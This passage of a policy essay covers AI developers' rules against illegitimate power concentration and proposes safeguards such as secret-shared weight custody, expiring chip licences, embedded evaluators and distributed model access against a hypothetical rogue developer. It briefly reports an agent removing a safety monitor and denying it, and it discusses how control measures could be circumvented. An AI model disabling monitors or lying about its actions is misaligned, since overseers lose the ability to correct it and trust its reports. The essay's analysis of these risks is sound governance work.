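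OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships separately commit the company to government uses that strengthen democracy and "avoid concentration of power". This commitment helps only if someone can check whether a classified use complies with it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* addresses seizures of power more directly. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, a passage that the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes. Under the constitution, Claude should not "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections and the press, and is acting openly. These criteria give Claude a reason to refuse even if a government has made its takeover technically legal, but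 they leave a great deal to Claude's judgement.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before it updated the rules, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

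The rules also may not cover the models most useful for seizing power. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI acknowledged that models without the usual restrictions can be useful for safety testing, and required the models it deploys publicly to follow the rules. Someone inside either company who wanted to take power would probably start with an unrestricted internal model.

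Both companies can rewrite their rules. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic has not named who must approve an amendment, but also says it is too early to make amendments difficult. Claude's highest priority is to avoid undermining legitimate human oversight, which includes Anthropic's decisions to retrain it or shut it down. There is a good reason for this, since a model that resisted correction could not be repaired if its values turned out to be wrong. But a company that can correct a model's mistakes can also retrain the model to stop objecting to a coup. Preventing that without making the model resist its owner requires giving someone else partial control over how the model is changed.

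### Dividing control before anyone has the advantage

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. One proposal is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among custodians such as the developer, a court, a regulator, a university and a foreign government. With a method called secret sharing, any three of the five could combine their pieces to unlock the model, but two could learn nothing about the key from theirs. Larkfield would need two other custodians to agree, so three refusals would stop it. If unlocking took four custodians, two refusals would stop it, but two careless or corrupt custodians could also shut down a model that hospitals needed.

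This custody arrangement fails if an uncooperative owner has ever held an unlocked copy. Training produces the weights on Larkfield's own machines, and the machines that run the model have to decrypt them. Custody would have to begin before training, on hardware that can run the model without letting Larkfield copy it. Such hardware exists, but a company that physically holds the chips and has years to study them might defeat it.

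A second approach is to use chips that need a new digital licence every 14 days, issued only with the custodians' approval. Larkfield's ninety-day run would need six renewals. If a judge ordered it to stop on day 30 and the custodians withheld the next licence, the chips would shut down after day 42 without a sheriff having to enter the building. This would work against an owner that merely stopped cooperating, but not against one that had found a way around the licence check, bought chips without it or gained control of the custodians. The chips that developers already own would also have to be modified or replaced.

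*Government evaluators inside companies*, which the draft SAFE AI Act would require, depend heavily on the owner's cooperation. Larkfield could revoke their passwords or show them a weaker model. But if it locked them out, the state would at least know that something was wrong. Congress could require electricity and cloud companies to cut off a training run as soon as the evaluators reported losing access, without waiting for a trial. Larkfield should be able to get a quick hearing in case the evaluators were mistaken.

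Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving several groups access to powerful AI so that no small group has it alone. A legislature, the courts and independent auditors could each have a capable model on computers that the developer did not control. If Larkfield stopped cooperating, it could withhold its next model but could not take back the ones these institutions already had. Those models would gradually fall behind newer ones, so this protection would be strongest in the first months of a dispute. Keeping models in more places would give spies more chances to steal one.

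A developer or president would accept these arrangements most readily while unsure of staying ahead, for the same reason that political parties tolerate independent courts when they expect to lose power some day. A developer or president who expects to stay ahead permanently starts to see the custodians as an obstacle, and the easiest time to remove them is before the powerful model is finished.
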